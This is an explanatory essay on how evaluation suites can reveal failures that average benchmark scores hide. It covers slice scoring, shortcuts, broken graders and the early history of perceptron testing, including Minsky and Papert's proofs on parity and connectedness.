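# How evaluation suites can expose failures that strong benchmark scores hide

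## What a benchmark score shows and what it leaves out

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. A developer runs a model on every item, scores each answer and reports the average. GSM8K, a well-known example, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a model gets credit for an item only if its final answer matches the reference answer exactly. Developers quote these averages when they release a model, and researchers use them to decide whether a new method beats an old one.

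*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research funder within the US military. DARPA had paid for AI projects that delivered little of the machine translation and object recognition they promised. In response, in the late 1980s it began posing concrete problems, releasing data for building models to solve them, and judging the results on data the models had not seen. This is still the usual method, with the addition of a public ranking. In MNIST, for example, models have to identify handwritten digits in small images, and current methods get about 99.87% right.

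Benchmarks test models on unseen data because a model can get every training item right by memorising it. The maker of a benchmark usually collects one large pool of items, releases part of it for training and keeps the rest for the test. In this ordinary held-out test, the test items are new to the model but come from the same source as the training items. The shared source lets a statistician interpret the score, but it is also the main weakness of the method.

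A model family is all the models that share an architecture, whatever their size or training data. The architecture specifies which quantities a model computes from which others, but not the numerical values set by training. Anything that follows from the architecture alone is true of every model in the family, including those not yet built. An evaluation suite is a set of tests chosen so that each can reveal a failure the others would miss. Ten benchmarks of exam questions, averaged into one score, are not a suite in this sense if all ten would miss some important failure.

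### What follows from a high score

A benchmark score by itself describes only how a model did on the items in the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka set three conditions for generalizing beyond those items: they played no part in making the model, they are drawn independently from one population, and there are enough of them. By the law of large numbers, the model's average on the test is then close to the average it would get over the whole population. For a score of 96% on 1,000 items, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points either way.

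In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is average performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is average performance across the larger universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to allow for chance in which questions were included in the test.

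A high score supports the conclusion that the model does well on average on items like those sampled. Any broader conclusion needs further assumptions, which people tend to make without noticing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on old AIME questions is good evidence that a model will do well on further AIME questions, but poor evidence that it will do well on the same problems with long, awkward numbers.

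*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a more general form of this difficulty with a legal example. Suppose a model correctly answers a set of legal questions, each with the relevant text supplied. Its ability could be described as general legal reasoning, answering legal questions from supplied text, or recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every correct answer. They imply different results only when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law, so adding more questions written under the same rule may not help show which description is right.

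Psychologists faced the problem earlier of whether tests of intelligence and personality measure what they are meant to measure. They call this property construct validity, and Cronbach and Meehl formalised it in 1955. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the benchmark articles presented evidence of construct validity.

### How an average hides a missing ability

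Suppose 40 of the 1,000 items on a test require a particular ability, such as handling negation or keeping track of the order of events. A model that lacks the ability entirely but gets everything else right scores 96%. If the test contains no such items, the same model scores 100%.

In general, let *p* be the share of items that need the ability, *a* the model's accuracy on the other items and *b* its accuracy on the ones that need it. The score is (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. When *p* is 0.04, reducing *b* from 1 to 0 lowers the score by only four points. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the drop is even smaller, because blind guessing gets about 10 of the 40 right and raises the score to 97%. When *p* is zero, *b* has no effect on the score.

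A model can score 96% on a benchmark while getting every item of one rare kind wrong, but a reader who sees only the score will probably assume the errors are scattered. Ranking models by score can also mislead. A second model that gets 95% of every kind of item right would rank below the first, even though it would be far better for anyone whose work consists mainly of the rare kind.

Exam marks are a more reliable guide to people's abilities than benchmark scores are to those of AI systems, because a person who can solve hard problems can usually solve easier, related ones. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts the gradual build-up of human understanding with the "jagged intelligence" of AI systems, which can surpass people at one task and fail at an elementary one.

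A blind spot is a kind of input on which a model fails and which its usual tests either omit or do not report separately. If the 40 items are in the test, evaluators only need to score them separately, as a slice, but this requires results for each item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such results should be published routinely, because a total score cannot distinguish real gains in ability from the effects of faulty items or leaked test questions.

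A benchmark can't detect a change in ability that is confined to kinds of problems it doesn't include. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place every item of a benchmark on a line from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and find the widest gap between items. If a model improves only on problems within a band of difficulty no wider than this gap, the band may lie wholly inside it. In that case, no statistical test on the benchmark's results can beat a blind guess about whether the model has improved, however many times the evaluators rerun the benchmark. The same argument applies to a loss of ability.

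Sun and colleagues analysed 25 popular benchmarks and found that large gaps in item difficulty were widespread. Their result probably understates the problem, because items also differ in the abilities they require. Two equally hard items can need quite different abilities, so a benchmark could have no gaps in difficulty and still lack a whole kind of task. This can happen unintentionally when items come from whatever datasets are available. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some of them that way.

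### Four causes of a failure

If an evaluator writes the missing items and a model with an excellent benchmark score gets them wrong, four different things may have happened.

The model may have reached a structural limit, meaning that no model of its family can do the task beyond some input size with given resources, however it is trained. For example, one family of models receives a sentence only as a tally of its words. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce the same tally, so every model in the family must give the same answer for both and will be wrong about who got bitten in at least one of them. This problem never arises with one-word inputs. In other families, the input size at which failure begins depends on resources such as memory or the number of computing steps.

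With a gap in training, the model family can learn the task, but this particular model saw too few examples of it, or none. A digit reader whose training images all came from people who write a plain seven may misread a seven with a bar through the stem. Adding some barred sevens to the training data would fix this. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) make the same distinction between "dataset weakness" and "model weakness", meaning a model family's inherent inability to handle something.

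A high score can also come from a shortcut, which is a rule that gives right answers on the usual test items but is not the rule the test's makers wanted to measure. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On the held-out test, the model outscored every leading image-reading model in their comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it had never received an X-ray, its answers must have relied on cues in the wording of the questions and in how the benchmark was put together. Holding out test questions did not prevent this, because the cues ran through the whole pool that the training and test questions came from.

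Finally, the fault may lie in the measurement, which can give a good answer the wrong score. The grading can be bad, and *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) also lists wrong answer keys and questions with several defensible answers. Such faults can be common, as they are in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Each task asks a model to add a feature to existing software, and hidden tests then check the code. OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), found that some hidden tests required details the instructions never mentioned, and so rejected code that worked. Others checked so little that incomplete code passed.

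OpenAI's partly automated review found 200 broken tasks among the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro, and software engineers hired by the company found 249. Leading models had by then passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice that other developers adopt SWE-Bench Pro in place of an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The older benchmark also had broken tasks. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI had reported that at least 59.4% of a group of problems that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions.

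All four causes can get the same item marked wrong, but their remedies have little in common. More training data may fix a gap in training. It may also fix a shortcut, if the new data includes items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. More data won't fix a structural limit, so the developer has to change the architecture or give the model more resources. A measurement fault lies in the test, so the developer needs to repair the test. Training the model until it passes would teach it to satisfy a faulty grader.

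Liu and colleagues tested two language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the empty phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence sharply reduced their accuracy, but one of the models recovered over 90% of the loss after further training on 100 such items. Misspelled words also hurt both models, and further training on misspelled examples hardly helped. This suggests that the problem with misspellings goes deeper than a gap in the training data, though it is far from proving that no amount of training would work. A single failure can also have several causes, and separating them takes further experiments.

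Evaluators do best to start with structural limits, which they can predict by proof before running any tests. The classic case is the perceptron, a neural network of the 1960s. Its makers knew some of its limits, but their demonstrations did not show them, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert later proved that it could not do certain tasks. Similar reasoning about current architectures yields new test items, and in document retrieval researchers have built a test set from a theorem. To expose shortcuts, evaluators alter items until the shortcut gives a wrong answer. To find failures nobody predicted, they collect tasks that people find easy and models get wrong. They can then use this material to decide what a suite should cover and how to score it, trace each failure to its cause, and judge how much they can claim from a good result.

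## What the first neural networks were tested on

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, proposed the perceptron in 1957. He meant it as a simplified model of the brain and took most of his tests from psychology. His book *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1962) contains the theory, dozens of pages of experiments and a list of deficiencies. The standard experiments on the simplest perceptrons could not have revealed the most important deficiency on that list.

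### How the perceptron worked

According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the best-known perceptron, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. An image fell on the sensors, which formed the retina. Fixed wiring connected each association unit to up to 40 randomly chosen sensors. The unit added the signals from some sensors, subtracted those from others, and fired if the total reached a threshold.

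Each association unit fed a response unit through an adjustable weight, which a small motor turned up or down. The response unit added the weights of all the firing association units, and the sign of the total determined which of two classes the image was assigned to. Training changed only these weights. In the most effective procedure, error correction, the trainer showed an image and adjusted the weights of the firing units only if the answer was wrong. Rosenblatt proved that this procedure finds a correct set of weights in finite time whenever one exists.

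### What it could do

Rosenblatt's standard task was to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The retina was a grid of 20 by 20 points with its opposite edges joined, so a bar that ran off one side continued on the other. Each bar was 4 points wide and 20 long, which gave 20 horizontal and 20 vertical bars. In one set of computer simulations with error correction, all ten perceptrons reached perfect performance within 300 presentations.

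The Mark I learned to tell the letter E from the letter X. Two versions with 240 association units learned the task perfectly. When the experimenters added visual noise, one stayed perfect and the other fell to about 75% accuracy. In another trial, the trainer gave the wrong label 30% of the time, and the machine still reached 100%.

Rosenblatt pointed out that every test image in his discrimination experiments had to be one that had occurred in training. A perfect score on 40 bars therefore showed that the machine could store the right answers for those bars, not that it had learned anything about direction.

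### Weak and pure generalisation

Rosenblatt distinguished two kinds of generalisation that a test might measure. In pure generalisation, a system that has learned to respond to a square on the left of the retina also responds correctly to a square on the right, which activates none of the same sensors. In the weak form, the new image may activate some of the same sensors as the old ones. Simple perceptrons were capable of only the weak form.

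The reason follows from the training rule. Take the simplest procedure, in which the trainer reinforces every image with its correct class, whatever the machine answered. Showing image *j*, whose class *y*<sub>*j*</sub> is +1 or −1, adds *y*<sub>*j*</sub> to the weight of every association unit that fires for it. If the trainer shows each image once, the total for a test image *x* is

*u*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *y*<sub>*j*</sub> *n*(*j*, *x*)

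where *n*(*j*, *x*) is the number of association units that fire for both *j* and *x*. Each training image thus casts a vote for its own class, and the size of the vote depends on how many units it shares with the test image. Shape matters only so far as it affects this overlap.

A small example shows the consequences. Suppose the retina has three rows and seven columns, and each association unit watches exactly one point. The trainer shows an X (class +1) and a plus sign (class −1), both in the three left-hand columns:

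```
#  .  #  .  .  .  .        .  #  .  .  .  .  .
.  #  .  .  .  .  .        #  #  #  .  .  .  .
#  .  #  .  .  .  .        .  #  .  .  .  .  .
```

Both figures use the centre point, so its two changes cancel. The weights after training are:

```
+1  -1  +1   0   0   0   0
-1   0  -1   0   0   0   0
+1  -1  +1   0   0   0   0
```

To classify a figure, the machine adds the weights of the points it covers.

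| Figure shown | Total for the X | Total for the plus sign |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | +4 | −4 |
| One outer point missing | +3 | −3 |
| Moved one column right | −3 | +1 |
| Moved four columns right | 0 | 0 |

The machine passes a test on slightly damaged figures. If the figures are shifted four columns, they share no points with the training figures, so the machine has no basis for classifying them. If they are shifted one column, it misclassifies both the X and the plus sign, because the X now covers points that belonged to the plus sign. An evaluator who tested only damaged figures would wrongly conclude that the machine recognises shapes robustly.

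In a real perceptron, each association unit was connected to several points in the image, so a figure in a new place would activate some of the same units as the training figures by chance. Rosenblatt showed that this overlap does not help the perceptron classify the figure when the two kinds of figure have equal areas and equal training, because the chance activations favoring one class balance those favoring the other.

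The failure is better described as a gap in training than as a structural limit, since the trainer can overcome it by showing the figures in every position. But the architecture means that this takes a great deal of training. Rosenblatt did it with squares and triangles on the 20 by 20 retina, and needed 800 different images and far more training than for the bars.

### Rosenblatt's more revealing experiments

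Some of Rosenblatt's less famous experiments came closer to showing what the machine had learned. In one, he used the same 40 bars but numbered them by position, putting the even ones in one class and the odd ones in the other. The two bars most similar to any given bar, each overlapping three quarters of its area, were now always in the opposite class.

For a machine with 100 association units and the same wiring parameters, the ratio of the squared average signal to the signal's variance fell from 2.912 on the original task to 0.502 on the new one. If the signals follow a normal distribution, these figures correspond to about 96% and 76% correct. A larger machine could still learn the second task. The images were identical in the two experiments, so the drop has to come from how the classes cut across the overlap between images.

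In another experiment, the machine received the bars in random order without a teacher, and each answer it gave reinforced that same answer. In every simulated run, it sorted the bars by position, putting ten neighbouring horizontal bars and ten neighbouring vertical bars in one class and the rest in the other. A person might expect it to separate horizontal from vertical. The same kind of machine could score perfectly on direction when a teacher supplied the labels, so the perfect score was poor evidence of which similarities the machine responded to.

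In a third experiment, Rosenblatt used the procedure that reinforces every image and showed the machine horizontal bars four times as often as vertical ones. As training went on, the machine got worse at the vertical bars, because the votes from the horizontal bars outweighed those from the vertical ones. A machine that always answered "horizontal" would still average 80% correct on such a mixture. Rosenblatt plotted the results for each kind of bar as well as the average, so his graph shows the failure clearly.

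### The limits Rosenblatt listed

Rosenblatt listed five deficiencies of the three-layer perceptron. It might need to be excessively large, and it might take too long to learn. It depended too much on an outside judge to tell it when it was right. It generalised poorly, and it could not adequately separate the essential parts of a complex scene.

He thought that poor generalisation made learning slow, because the trainer had to show an unduly large sample of each class. He also thought that the inability to find parts made machines large, because they needed a characteristic set of association units for every possible whole scene. His extreme example was adding up a million digits. A three-layer perceptron would have to represent all 10<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible sequences of digits, while a machine that could attend to one digit at a time and keep a running total would need only about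 10<sup>8</sup> states.

Separating parts includes telling a figure from its background. In trials on the Mark I, a perceptron trained to respond to an X usually did so when other patterns were present, but it also responded quite often to triangles, squares and other letters. Rosenblatt drew two versions of an E among stray lines. People find the E easily in one and have trouble in the other, while a simple perceptron would show little or no difference. The comparison is useful because it shows which items are hard for the machine as well as how many it gets wrong.

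Rosenblatt's perceptrons also could not learn relations such as "the triangle is inside the circle" unless they were taught every case separately. As Olazaran recounts, Rosenblatt called the problems of figure and ground and of abstract relations "the most baffling impediments" to progress, and admitted that little had been done to solve them. He did know that a proper test for a relation should use training examples whose parts neither resemble the test figures nor overlap them on the retina.

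Rosenblatt's appendix lists 16 "standard diagnostic experiments". The first nine were for the simpler machines, and eight of those used the bars. Only the eleventh tests what happens when figures move or otherwise change as a whole. The machine learns to tell two new figures apart and then has to classify transformed versions of them. Rosenblatt applied this test to a later design with an extra layer, which he expected to generalise better. He had already worked out that the simple perceptron could not do this, and he said so in the text, but a reader who looked only at the learning curves would have missed it.

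### Minos and the move to separate test sets

Other groups also tested their machines on the training images. Between 1960 and 1965, a team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), including Charles Rosen and Ted Brain, built a machine called Minos for the US Army. A bank of 100 lenses projected copies of each image through 100 photographic masks, each of which picked out a feature. The resulting 100 signals went to 66 trainable units, giving 6,600 adjustable weights.

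Olazaran describes an early trial of Minos with 75 slides of military map symbols. The slides covered 15 categories, and the five slides in each differed by small shifts or rotations. After 75 passes through the set, Minos still made about five errors per pass, or roughly 7%. Training stopped because the slide projector broke down. The team had measured performance only on the slides used in training, and Olazaran notes that results on new slides are always worse.

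The trial showed that Minos had trouble with map symbols, but even a perfect score would not have shown that it could recognise them, because it could have memorised the labels. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had found that a single trainable unit could learn, on average, about twice as many random patterns as it had weights. Each of the 66 units in Minos had 100 weights, so by this rule one unit could memorise arbitrary yes-or-no labels for about 200 patterns, well over the 75 in the trial.

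W. H. Highleyman of Bell Laboratories addressed the problem in *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962), treating a measured error rate as a statistical estimate and asking how best to divide a limited supply of samples between designing a recogniser and testing it. He also collected hand-printed letters and digits that other researchers later used. In *Experiments with Highleyman's Data* (1968), John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart of SRI estimated how often people misread the characters and suggested this as a standard for machines. Munson and Duda had both worked on Minos. Practice changed gradually, but by the late 1980s DARPA was building its evaluations around unseen data.

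Separate test data rules out pure memorisation, but it would have done much less to expose weak generalisation. If Rosenblatt had held back one of his 40 bars at random, its two nearest neighbours would usually have been in the training set, each with the same label and three quarters of its area in common. The perceptron would probably have classified it correctly. To expose the failure, he would have had to hold back a whole region of the retina for each kind of figure.

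### The tank story and the Bach chorales

A famous story about a misleading test describes a neural network that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. In a common version, researchers working for the US Army took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of the photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. But when the Army tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

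The story is probably a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects dozens of tellings, found none that led back to a report of the experiment. The details conflict. The tanks may be American, Soviet or plywood, and the date ranges from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War. Some versions put the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. In others, the clue is the angle of the shadows or the way someone developed the film. The earliest published versions in the collection date from the early 1990s, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, helped spread the story.

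In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall of the company Philco-Ford did build a layered network to find tanks in aerial photographs, and they published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The images first went through a filter that removed differences in overall brightness, so the network could hardly have used those differences to tell sunny pictures from cloudy ones.

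The essay traces the legend to a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone had checked. According to the essay, people repeated his suggestion until it was treated as a finding. This account is a reconstruction, and there is no proof in the essay that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work, but it fits the evidence better than the usual story does.

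The essay quotes a similar story that Marvin Minsky told in 2011. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell scores of Bach chorales from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the pages and noticed that one set had single whole notes in one of the lower corners, where the other usually had four quarter notes. The friend checked the data and told Minsky he had guessed right.

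This is better evidence than the tank story, since Minsky said he had found the clue himself and the friend had confirmed it. But he was recalling it decades later, did not name the friend, and was unsure whether it was the left corner or the right. He also did not mention the obvious test of covering the corner on every page to see whether the perceptron still worked. In the same interview he told the tank story as fact, in a version where the film had been developed differently, so his memory deserves some caution.

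In the chest X-ray benchmark, a documented case of the same kind, holding out test questions did not remove the cues. That case shows the danger is real without either anecdote.

### Lessons for designing tests

An evaluator should group test items by how they relate to the training items and score each group separately. For the perceptron, the groups would be images seen in training, new images that share sensors with them, and new images that share none. Counting shared sensors makes sense for a perceptron because its answers depend on shared association units. For other kinds of model, the hard part is finding the right measure of overlap, which has to be based on how the model works.

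Changing the question while keeping the same images, as Rosenblatt did with the odd and even bars, takes little work and rules out many explanations for a lower score, such as blurrier or less familiar pictures. But the new question may also be harder for people, so a drop in the score supports a particular explanation only if researchers used that explanation to predict the drop beforehand.

Researchers can prevent a tank problem by controlling how they collect the data. A photographer could take each scene with and without the tank from the same spot, within minutes, and vary which comes first. The picture without the tank then serves as a control item. Fredkin's question also suggests an easy check, which is to measure the average brightness of each photograph and see how well brightness alone predicts the label. If it predicts the label well, a high score is no evidence that the network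 can find tanks. The same check works for any clue someone can name, and later researchers developed more systematic tests for shortcuts.

Nobody can list every possible clue, but a network's architecture can suggest where to look first. Rosenblatt worked out from the wiring and the training rule, without an experiment, that a simple perceptron would fail on shifted figures. His argument applied to a given course of training, while Minsky and Seymour Papert asked the harder question of what the machine could not do however it was trained.

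## How Minsky and Papert found tasks that perceptrons cannot do

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that perceptrons could "probably never" recognise the class of figures that have two separate parts (quoted in Olazaran). At the time this was only a guess. A perceptron that failed on such figures might have been too small or have had too little training. Minsky and Seymour Papert, who arrived at MIT in 1963, spent the following years replacing the guess with proofs. They published the first proofs in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) and a fuller set in *Perceptrons* (1969).

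By then perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with Rosenblatt's design. According to the book's introduction, the machines usually did well on very simple problems but much worse as tasks got harder, and making a machine bigger or running it longer seldom helped. Minsky and Papert suspected that even the apparent successes usually came from a small part of the network and had little to do with the network as a whole.

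Minsky and Papert wanted to know what every perceptron of a given kind would get wrong, whatever its weights. An experiment could not have settled this, because it tests one machine with one set of weights. In *Reading Perceptrons*, a guide to the mathematics of their book, Yuxi Liu (2023) quotes a passage where they imagine a reader asking why they didn't just take a perceptron and see if it could recognise connected figures, and they answer only "No."

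### Order

In their theory the retina is a grid of points, a figure is the set of points that are active, and a predicate is a yes-or-no property of the figure. A perceptron computes a predicate in two stages. A fixed set of features φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … each give 1 or 0 for the figure *X*, and the perceptron answers yes if

*a*<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub>(*X*) + *a*<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub>(*X*) + … > θ

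where the *a*'s are weights and θ is the threshold. The features play the part of Rosenblatt's association units, so training cannot change them.

Minsky and Papert required each feature to be local, because an unrestricted feature could be the predicate itself, leaving nothing to prove. They tried two versions of this requirement. In a diameter-limited perceptron, the points that a feature depends on must all lie within a circle of fixed size. In an order-limited perceptron, each feature can depend on at most *k* points, which can lie anywhere. The order of a predicate is the smallest *k* for which some perceptron can compute it. Limiting the features was realistic, since each association unit in the Mark I was wired to only a small share of the sensors.

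Convexity has a low order. A solid figure fails to be convex if two of its points have a midpoint outside the figure. A perceptron can therefore test for convexity with one feature for every pair of points, which fires when both points are in the figure and their midpoint is not. It answers "convex" if no feature fires. Each feature depends on three points, so the order is at most 3, even on a retina of a million points.

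Other results in Minsky and Papert show how poorly the order of a task matches its apparent difficulty:

| Property of the figure | Order |
|---|---|
| More than *m* points are active | 1 |
| Exactly *m* points are active | 2 |
| It is solid and convex | at most 3 |
| It is the outline of a complete circle | at most 4 |
| It is connected | grows with the retina |
| It has an odd number of active points | the number of points in the retina |

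Two easy predicates can also combine into a hard one. Minsky and Papert divide the retina into three equal regions, A, B and C. The predicate "more active points in A than in C" has order 1, and so does "more active points in B than in C". But the order of "both of these are true" grows without limit as the retina gets larger. An evaluator who tested the two abilities separately would miss this failure, so a suite needs items that require both at once.

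### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. Suppose a single threshold unit, wired directly to the inputs with weights *a* and *b*, could compute it. Four conditions would have to hold:

- neither input active: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first active: *a* > θ
- only the second active: *b* > θ
- both active: *a* + *b* ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so *a* + *b* > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no such weights exist.

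Minsky and Papert preferred a second proof because it extends to larger cases. Swapping the two inputs never changes the right answer, so if the weights (*a*, *b*) work, (*b*, *a*) work too, and so does their average, which gives both inputs the same weight *c*. The total is then *ct*, where *t* is the number of active inputs. This total would have to be at or below the threshold when *t* is 0, above it when *t* is 1, and at or below it again when *t* is 2. That is impossible because the graph of *ct* is a straight line, which can't go up and come back down.

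The common claim that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or is true only of a unit with no features between it and the inputs. With one added feature that fires when both inputs are active, the unit can compute the total *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 2*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, which is 1 when exactly one input is active and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or has order 2, meaning that it needs features that depend on two inputs, and Rosenblatt's association units could combine far more than two.

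### The parity proof

The parity task is to decide whether the number of active points is odd, so exclusive-or is parity on two points. The proof for *n* points starts from the assumption that some perceptron of order *k* computes parity.

The first step is to simplify the features. A mask is a feature that fires when every point in a given set is active. Any feature that depends on *k* points is a weighted sum of masks of at most *k* points. For example, exclusive-or is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 2*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. The supposed perceptron therefore needs only these masks as features.

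Rearranging the points of the retina doesn't change how many are active, so a copy of the perceptron with its points rearranged also computes parity. Minsky and Papert average the weights over all possible rearrangements. For an odd figure every copy's total is above the threshold, so the average is too, and for an even figure the average is at or below it. The averaged perceptron therefore still computes parity, and all its masks of the same size have the same weight, written *b*<sub>*j*</sub> for masks of *j* points.

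The total now depends only on *t*, the number of active points. The number of *j*-point masks that fire is the number of ways to choose *j* points from *t*, or *t*(*t* − 1)…(*t* − *j* + 1)/*j*!. This count is a polynomial in *t* of degree *j*. Multiplying each count by *b*<sub>*j*</sub>, adding the results and subtracting the threshold gives a polynomial *P*(*t*) of degree at most *k*.

*P* must be positive when *t* is odd and zero or negative when *t* is even. Raising the threshold slightly makes any zeros negative and keeps the positive values positive. *P* then changes sign *n* times as *t* goes from 0 to *n*, and it has to cross zero each time. A polynomial with *n* separate zeros has degree at least *n*, so *k* is at least *n*. Masks of up to *n* points are enough to compute any predicate, so the order of parity is exactly *n*, which means that at least one feature has to depend on every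 point in the retina.

By the same reasoning, "exactly *m* points are active" needs only order 2, because a parabola can be above the threshold at a single value of *t* and below it on either side.

Parity also needs very large weights. In the averaged perceptron, the weight for masks of *j* points must be at least 2<sup>*j*−1</sup> in size for the totals for odd and even figures to differ by at least 1. With 20 points, the largest weight is at least 524,288. If each correction changes a weight by one unit, the trainer has to show the fully active figure at least that many times, because no other figure activates the mask covering all 20 points. Minsky and Papert called the effect on learning machines "practically fatal". Rosenblatt proved that training finds the right weights in finite time, but that time can be too long to be practical even when a perceptron has all the features it needs.

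### What a parity test would have to contain

For example, with 10 inputs, the rule "answer odd if any point is active" has order 1 and is right on all 11 figures with at most one active point. Of all 1,024 possible figures, it is right on 513 (50.1%): the empty figure and the 512 with an odd number of active points. If an evaluator collected only figures with at most one active point and held some back at random for testing, the rule would score 100%.

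Adding figures with two active points to the test would expose this rule, but a perceptron of order 2 could still pass by computing *t* − *t*(*t* − 1), which is positive only when *t* is 1. That rule classifies all 56 figures with at most two active points correctly, but only 522 of the full 1,024.

A machine that cannot compute parity can still score above 50%, so 50% is the wrong baseline. The order-1 rule "answer odd if at least five points are active" gets 638 of the 1,024 patterns right, or 62.3%, because it happens to be correct when four or five points are active, which are among the most common counts. An evaluator who took 50% as chance might think the machine had partly learned parity.

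The theorem also doesn't imply a low score. A perceptron of order 9, one less than the task needs, can get 1,023 of the 1,024 figures right and fail only when all ten points are active. A random sample of 100 different figures would include that one less than a tenth of the time. The proof is useful to a test designer because it identifies the figure to add.

### Connectedness

A figure is connected if a path through neighbouring active points joins any two of its points. Minsky and Papert's proof for diameter-limited perceptrons needs only four figures. In this version of them, each figure has three long bars and a short joint at either end:

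```
#########    #########    #########    #########
#.......#    ........#    #........    .........
#########    #########    #########    #########
.........    #........    ........#    #.......#
#########    #########    #########    #########

two pieces   one piece    one piece    two pieces
```

If the bars are long enough, no feature can depend on points at both ends. Moving the left joint down then changes the perceptron's total by the same amount wherever the right joint is, and the same holds for moving the right joint. The first figure is not connected but the second and third are, so each move has to raise the total for the perceptron to classify all three correctly. The fourth figure combines both moves, so its total rises by both amounts and the perceptron wrongly classifies it as connected. This is exclusive-or again, with the joint positions as the inputs.

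The argument fails for order-limited perceptrons, since one feature could depend on both joints. For these, Minsky and Papert used a retina with 2*m* + 1 rows of 4*m*² points. Every odd-numbered row is full, and the *m* even-numbered rows may contain any number of active points. The figure is connected exactly when each even-numbered row has at least one active point joining the full rows above and below it.

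Averaging over rearrangements within each row turns the total into a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the row counts *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*m*</sub>. Substituting *x*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*t* − (2*i* − 1))² gives a polynomial in *t* of degree at most 2*k*. At each odd *t* from 1 to 2*m* − 1, one row count is zero and the figure is disconnected. At each even *t* from 0 to 2*m*, no row count is zero and the figure is connected. The right answer therefore switches 2*m* times, which requires a polynomial of degree at least 2*m*, so *k* is at least *m*.

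The retina in this proof has roughly 8*m*³ points, so the order grows at least as fast as the cube root of the retina's size. Minsky and Papert improved this lower bound to the square root while the 1967 paper was at the proof stage. When opposite edges of the retina are joined, the order grows in proportion to the retina's size. If a retina joined this way had 100 by 100 points, some features would have to depend on many hundreds of points each.

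One of Minsky and Papert's examples could be used as a test set with almost no changes. It has three in-between rows of four points each, with six of the 12 points active. The figure is connected if the rows contain 4, 1 and 1 active points, but not if they contain 3, 3 and 0. Both kinds of figure have six active points, six pairs within a row and nine pairs across rows, so averaging over rearrangements gives them the same total in any perceptron of order 2. There are 48 figures of each kind, and no order-2 perceptron can classify all 96 correctly. Each kind acts as a control for the other, because neither the number of active points nor the number of pairs shows whether a figure is connected.

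A program that examines the points one after another, by contrast, can decide parity by remembering one bit. It can decide connectedness by tracing the figure's outlines while keeping track of two positions, which takes about 40 bits on a retina of a million points. Since a modest machine can do both tasks, the comparison suggests that perceptrons fail because of the way they add up independent local evidence.

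### A rule that passes the wrong test

Bounded order does allow one useful measurement of how a figure hangs together. The Euler number of a figure is the number of its separate pieces minus the number of its holes. Liu gives the formula from the book:

*E* = active points − pairs of neighbouring active points + two-by-two blocks of active points

The largest mask here covers four points, so the formula has order 4 on a retina of any size. A perceptron can compare *E* with a threshold by giving these masks weights of 1, −1 and 1.

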